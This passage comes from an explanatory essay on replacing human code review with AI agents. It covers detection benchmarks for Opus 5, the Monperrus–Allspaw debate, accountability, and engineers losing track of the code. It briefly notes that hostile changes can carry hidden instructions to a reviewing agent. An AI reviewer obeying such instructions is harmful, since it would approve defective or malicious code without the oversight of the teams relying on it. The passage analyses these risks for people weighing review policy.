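The 50 percent isn't a measurement of how good people are at review. Yang and colleagues filled half of the benchmark with bugs that reviewers had caught and the other half with bugs that surfaced after merging, so people score 100 percent on one half and zero on the other. The combined score follows from this and from Opus 5's 64.2 percent on the second half:

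0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

While building the benchmark, the researchers found similar numbers of the two kinds of bug, 49.7 and 50.3 percent, but they note that the balance would differ in projects with stricter or looser review. If people caught 30 percent of a project's bugs, adding human review to Opus 5 would raise detection by about 6 percentage points, from 69 to 75 percent. If they caught 70 percent, the gain would be about 14 points, from 75 to 89 percent. These figures all exclude bugs that nobody has noticed.

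The combined score also holds only if people work as they did in the original reviews, without seeing Opus 5's findings. The developers in Tufano's experiment searched less widely when they had an AI review. If people only confirm or reject what the agent reports, the team scores at most the agent's 71.9 percent while also paying for the human time.

Both can also miss the same defect, as they did with the Claude Code bug of March 2026.

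### Should human review be mandatory?

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that agents can serve four goals of code review faster and more cheaply than human reviewers. The goals come from research at Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then try a fix and run it, at any hour and on every commit.

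Monperrus also criticizes the usual compromise, in which an AI writes the code and a person must approve it. AI-written code is often plausible and internally consistent, so a person reading the diff has trouble finding subtle errors. The reviewer sees that the tests pass and approves the change. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and approval becomes more of a formality. Monperrus would instead have independent agents review routine changes, such as small features, bug fixes and dependency updates, and call in people when an agent is uncertain or the change is risky. People would still decide on new architecture, security-critical code in regulated systems and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

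John Allspaw, who writes for the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, replied in August with *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026). The main objection is to the argument's method, which Allspaw calls the substitution myth. The method is to divide a person's work into functions, show that a machine can perform each one, and conclude that the person is redundant. Allspaw thinks this leaves out what people do by combining those functions and adapting to the situation.

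When an experienced engineer can't understand a change, the confusion is itself a finding, because it means the code is too complex or its purpose is unclear. A colleague can also ask whether the change should exist at all, notice that something is missing, or remember facts that may not be in the repository, such as that the same service failed last Tuesday or that the lawyers want a certain field kept out of the logs.

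The evidence supports parts of both arguments. Monperrus is right that much human review is thin. At the company that doubled its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so nobody reviewing those said they were confused or asked whether the change was necessary. Allspaw describes what a good reviewer can do but gives no figures on how often reviewers do it. But in the study of instruction files for coding agents, people pointed out missing content far more often than AI reviewers did, which fits Allspaw's point about omissions.

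The weakest part of Monperrus's argument is the evidence that agents are ready to take over approval. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, where agents went from solving under 2 percent of real programming tasks to more than 70 percent. SWE-bench measures how well agents repair a known problem, but approval requires judging finished work, and none of the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested did much better than chance at that.

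Monperrus proposes reducing missed defects by having several independent agents review each change and requiring all of them to approve it. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and in the N-version experiment Monperrus ran with Ron and Baudry, they often made the same ones. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against hostile changes that contain hidden instructions to the reviewing agent.

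Both positions want people involved in risky changes, but they differ over routine ones. Yang and colleagues would allow review without people only for narrow changes with little potential for harm, and Meta already merges many such changes automatically. Much therefore depends on the rule for classifying a change as routine. For example, the rewritten ownership check on the invoice page was only four lines long, in a file with an ordinary name, and would have looked like a bug fix.

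### Who answers for the change

Organisations have adopted opposite rules on human review. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, which maintains a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code.

Monperrus treats accountability mainly as a governance question. A company can answer for an AI gate as it does for its other automated checks, and it should examine a product's ethics when it sets requirements and after release. Allspaw objects that accountability also affects review quality, because people look harder when they know they'll have to answer for the result. An agent bears no consequences if it approves a bad change.

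That effect depends partly on colleagues. Alami (2025) interviewed software engineers for *Engagement in Code Review* and found that accountability in peer review works like a social contract, in which engineers feel they owe good code to the team as well as to themselves. With an AI reviewer, only the personal obligation remains. A conscientious engineer may still work just as carefully, but a team can't rely on everyone being conscientious when a deadline is close.

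Making someone accountable for a change does not by itself give them the means to check it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49 percent of developers said code authors were unable to explain or justify their changes more often than before AI-assisted programming, while 26 percent said this happened less often. One interviewee described coaching an author's AI through the author, who contributed little. If the author can't explain the invoice page and the reviewer sees only a clean result, the change may have a named approver even though neither person knows who can read the invoices.

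Apart from suggestions for using AI reviewers, developers in the survey most often ranked two suggestions among the most helpful: having authors review their own change before submitting it, and giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. Both give the reviewer information that an AI's verdict leaves out.

### Losing track of the code

Reviewing is also how many engineers learn what their colleagues have changed. One interviewee called it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and so was reluctant to let an agent do it alone. Sixty-two percent of survey respondents agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. Forty-three percent agreed that it had become less useful for understanding the codebase, and 38 percent disagreed.

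*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' public discussions, proposes that shallow reviews leave developers with a poorer understanding of the code and less practice at reviewing, which makes their later reviews worse too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, even though they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important points, rotating the people who supervise, and regular practice without the AI.

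These are mostly arguments and self-reports, and some evidence points the other way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79 percent of those who described how they used AI for review used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading. In the Beko survey, eight of the 22 developers thought the AI reviewer had helped knowledge sharing, and none thought it had harmed it. An AI's explanation may well teach an engineer more than an approval without comments would.

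Monperrus accepts that teams could lose the informal conversations in which they share knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and structured mentoring. Both would take some of the time that ending mandatory review is supposed to save engineers.
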